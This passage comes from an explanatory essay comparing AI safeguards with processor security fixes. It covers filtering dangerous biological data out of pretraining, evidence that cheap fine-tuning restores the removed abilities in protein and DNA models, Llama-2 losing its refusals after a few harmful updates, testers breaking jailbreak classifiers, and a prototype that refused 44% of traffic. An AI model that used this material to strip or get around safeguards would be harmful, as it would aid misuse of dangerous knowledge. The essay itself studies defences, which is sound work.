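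### Removing dangerous material before training

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, the material it first learns from. No prompt can make a model reveal what it never learned. This protection is part of the weights, so unlike a classifier, it comes with every copy of an open-weight model. Within one subject, filtering comes closer than the other defenses to removing the cause.

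*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by removing biology text that could help with both research and weapons from language models' training data. The filtered models kept their general abilities but did poorly on questions chosen to represent dangerous biological knowledge. They still did poorly after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. By comparison, Llama-2 lost most of its refusals after four to six updates on harmful examples in the experiment described earlier.

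The filter also removed a significant amount of harmless text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same research, takes this as evidence that filtering is practical, because the models still performed almost as well as unfiltered ones and a better filter could remove less. Specialists in the filtered subject would probably notice a bigger difference than general tests show.

The UK AI Security Institute published a less encouraging result in October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained ESM-2-type models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

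AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable" against fine-tuning. Filtering made the models worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The effect was strongest for viruses that infect humans, and strict filtering worked better on larger models. But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing virus families restored the lost performance. This cost about $80 in computing time for the largest model and less for smaller ones.

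The two results are compatible because the models learn different things. A protein model may need only a fairly small set of sequences to recover its ability, whereas a chatbot that explains laboratory work draws on many kinds of text. The $80 figure also leaves out the skill and data the attacker needs, though these may not be much of an obstacle for viral proteins. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model if the missing data is public. It cites an experiment in which training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans partly restored the abilities of Evo 2, a DNA model. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

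Filtering should protect a hosted model for longer, because the company hosting it can refuse to fine-tune it on dangerous material. But if the model has a search tool, it might find the missing information online and use it in an answer. Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with legitimate uses for it. A vaccine researcher who needs good predictions about viral proteins would have to use another model. In cybersecurity, the knowledge needed to repair a vulnerability overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to exploit it, so filtering it out would probably make the model a worse programmer.

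### Whether protection has become cheaper

The slowdown from protecting processors fell most where manufacturers removed the cause. Chips without the Meltdown flaw are faster and safer than older chips with the software patch. Where the cause remained, faster protection such as eIBRS has been less reliable. Linux also sped up some programs by no longer applying SSBD to them automatically, but this reduced their protection.

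In the 2026 comparison, Anthropic's newest classifier system used roughly 1/29 as much compute as its oldest, with no measured loss of strength. The first attempt at a more practical system was less successful: testers broke that version of the 2025 design, but not the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 2026 results cover only attacks by one group of testers on one subject. Automated attacks like UK AISI's could also make the same safeguards easier to break, even if the safeguards themselves don't change.

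Classifiers could be made to use so much less computation because most conversations are obviously harmless, and a quick check can pass them without further work. A processor makes millions of guesses every second and has no similarly quick way to tell which ones an attacker has influenced, so secure-speculation designs delay harmless work too. Cloudflare's system does detect and isolate suspicious programs, but it works on whole programs instead of individual guesses.

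The drawbacks of stronger fixes therefore explain more about why Spectre persists than about why jailbreaks do. Chip makers know they could end Spectre attacks by giving up speculation, but they have decided that the speed matters more. AI developers have no such option short of refusing nearly everything. Even the prototype that refused 44% of Claude.ai's traffic gave some harmful answers to people who kept trying to jailbreak it.
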